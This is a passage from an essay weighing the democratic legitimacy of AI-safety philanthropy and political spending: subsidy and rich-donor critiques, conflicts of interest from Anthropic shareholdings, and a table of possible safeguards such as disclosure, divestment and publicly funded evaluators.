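The political theorist Rob Reich argues in *Just Giving* (2018) that foundations turn private wealth into public power. Foundations answer to neither voters nor customers, and taxpayers subsidise them through deductions for donors' gifts. Reich still defends them for one purpose, which he calls discovery. They can pay for long, risky experiments that neither companies nor elected governments will fund, and then offer the results to the public to accept or reject.

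By this standard, foundations do well to fund research on how to test AI models and pilot projects that Congress may later copy. Paying to elect the members who vote on whether to copy them is much harder to defend. But the argument about subsidy counts against the research grants, even though election spending makes people angrier, because taxpayers help pay for gifts to research charities, which are deductible, and not for gifts to super PACs, which aren't.

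Emma Saunders-Hastings goes further in *Private Virtues, Public Vices* (2022), arguing that philanthropy can be objectionable even when it does good, because it lets some citizens make decisions that everyone should make as equals. For example, the public benefited from the investigation of OpenAI's agents, but nobody elected Redwood's funders, and the public could not make them continue if they lost interest.

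The objection applies more strongly to elections. In Oregon, one out-of-state donor financed most of the advertising for Carrick Flynn. Voters rejected Flynn, but they couldn't choose which subject would dominate their primary.

Campaign Legal Center makes a similar argument about the AI industry, which it says drowns out ordinary people. It counts Anthropic's political gifts alongside those of OpenAI's executives and Andreessen Horowitz, and doesn't excuse them because Anthropic supports regulation. It recommends stronger disclosure, strict enforcement of the rule that outside groups must act independently of candidates, and an end to the legal framework that lets corporations and billionaires spend without limit. Nothing in this reasoning exempts Tallinn or Moskovitz, although the group is criticizing the industry.

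Donors usually reply that if they alone hold back, industry will lobby unopposed. AI companies already spend far more than independent safety groups on federal lobbying. If a safety donor withdrew for democratic reasons, Congress would hear even less from people who want stricter rules, and the companies' influence would be no more democratic than before.

Advocates can consistently use the current campaign finance rules while campaigning to change them. In 2014, Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who signed the statement against Anthropic, set up a super PAC called Mayday to elect members of Congress who would limit super PACs. It spent about $10 million, and most of its candidates in competitive races lost, which suggests that this approach may not work.

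This reply justifies only spending that answers the industry's, so it defends lobbying much better than it defends spending on the 2026 elections, where safety and populist groups outspent the industry's super PACs. It also assumes that the donors speak for people who would otherwise go unheard. Most Americans do want more regulation of AI, which makes the reply much stronger than it would be for an unpopular cause. But many of them care most about jobs, electricity bills or data centres, so donors who pay to make catastrophic risk the top priority are choosing among the public's worries as well as representing them.

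### What would answer each charge

The two charges need different remedies, and a funder that adopts the wrong one will satisfy nobody.

| Safeguard | Does it answer the capture charge? | Does it answer the rich-donor charge? |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of grants and shareholdings | Partly: others can check for conflicts | Partly: voters learn who is paying |
| Selling AI shares | Mostly, for the financial motive, but personal ties remain | No |
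| Varied donors | Yes, if their money comes from different sources | Partly: no single donor decides |
| Public positions against a funder's interests | Yes: this is the best evidence of independence | No |
| Support for limits on political money | No | Yes, if the donor would obey them too |

Disclosure is the easiest remedy, and Moskovitz and Tuna have not gone far enough with it. They could name the nonprofit that holds their Anthropic shares, say how many it holds, and publish a plan for selling them. Readers currently have only an unnamed nonprofit and an estimate on X to go on, which makes Bass's story look more plausible than it should. Grantees could also state in their comments to agencies which of their funders own shares in a company affected by the rule.

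Selling the shares would end the odd arrangement in which a foundation's spending on AI safety depends partly on an AI company's success. An independent trustee could sell a fixed number each quarter, so that nobody at Good Ventures or Coefficient decided when to sell. Selling could leave much less money for grants, because the shares might keep rising in value. A funder that thinks AI could become catastrophic within a few years may decide that the extra credibility is worth more than the lost money.

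Having several donors protects a group less if their money comes from the same company. A group that gets a fifth of its budget from each of five people passes the usual test of donor diversity, but if four of them are Anthropic employees, 80 per cent of its money depends on one company. This problem will grow when employees can give away their shares in 2027. Groups could ask donors where their money comes from and limit how much of their funding comes from any one AI company's stock.

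A better arrangement may be to fund evaluators without any philanthropic money. Wei and his colleagues recommend independent sources of funding and more technical expertise inside government. Congress could charge large AI companies a fee and let a federal agency choose and pay the evaluators, so that neither the companies nor Good Ventures would control the budget. Until then, foundations are filling a gap. Berger told Semafor that government AI safety institutes in the United States and Britain have struggled to keep their staff, and said of the AI companies that "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves".

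Public First Action needs the fourth safeguard more than any foundation's grantee does, because so much of its money comes directly from Anthropic. It could publish the provisions it wants in a federal law, mark the ones that Anthropic's October draft lacked, and campaign for those by name. Voters and legislators could then tell whether it was working for AI safeguards or for its largest known donor. Prospective donors could ask for that list before giving.
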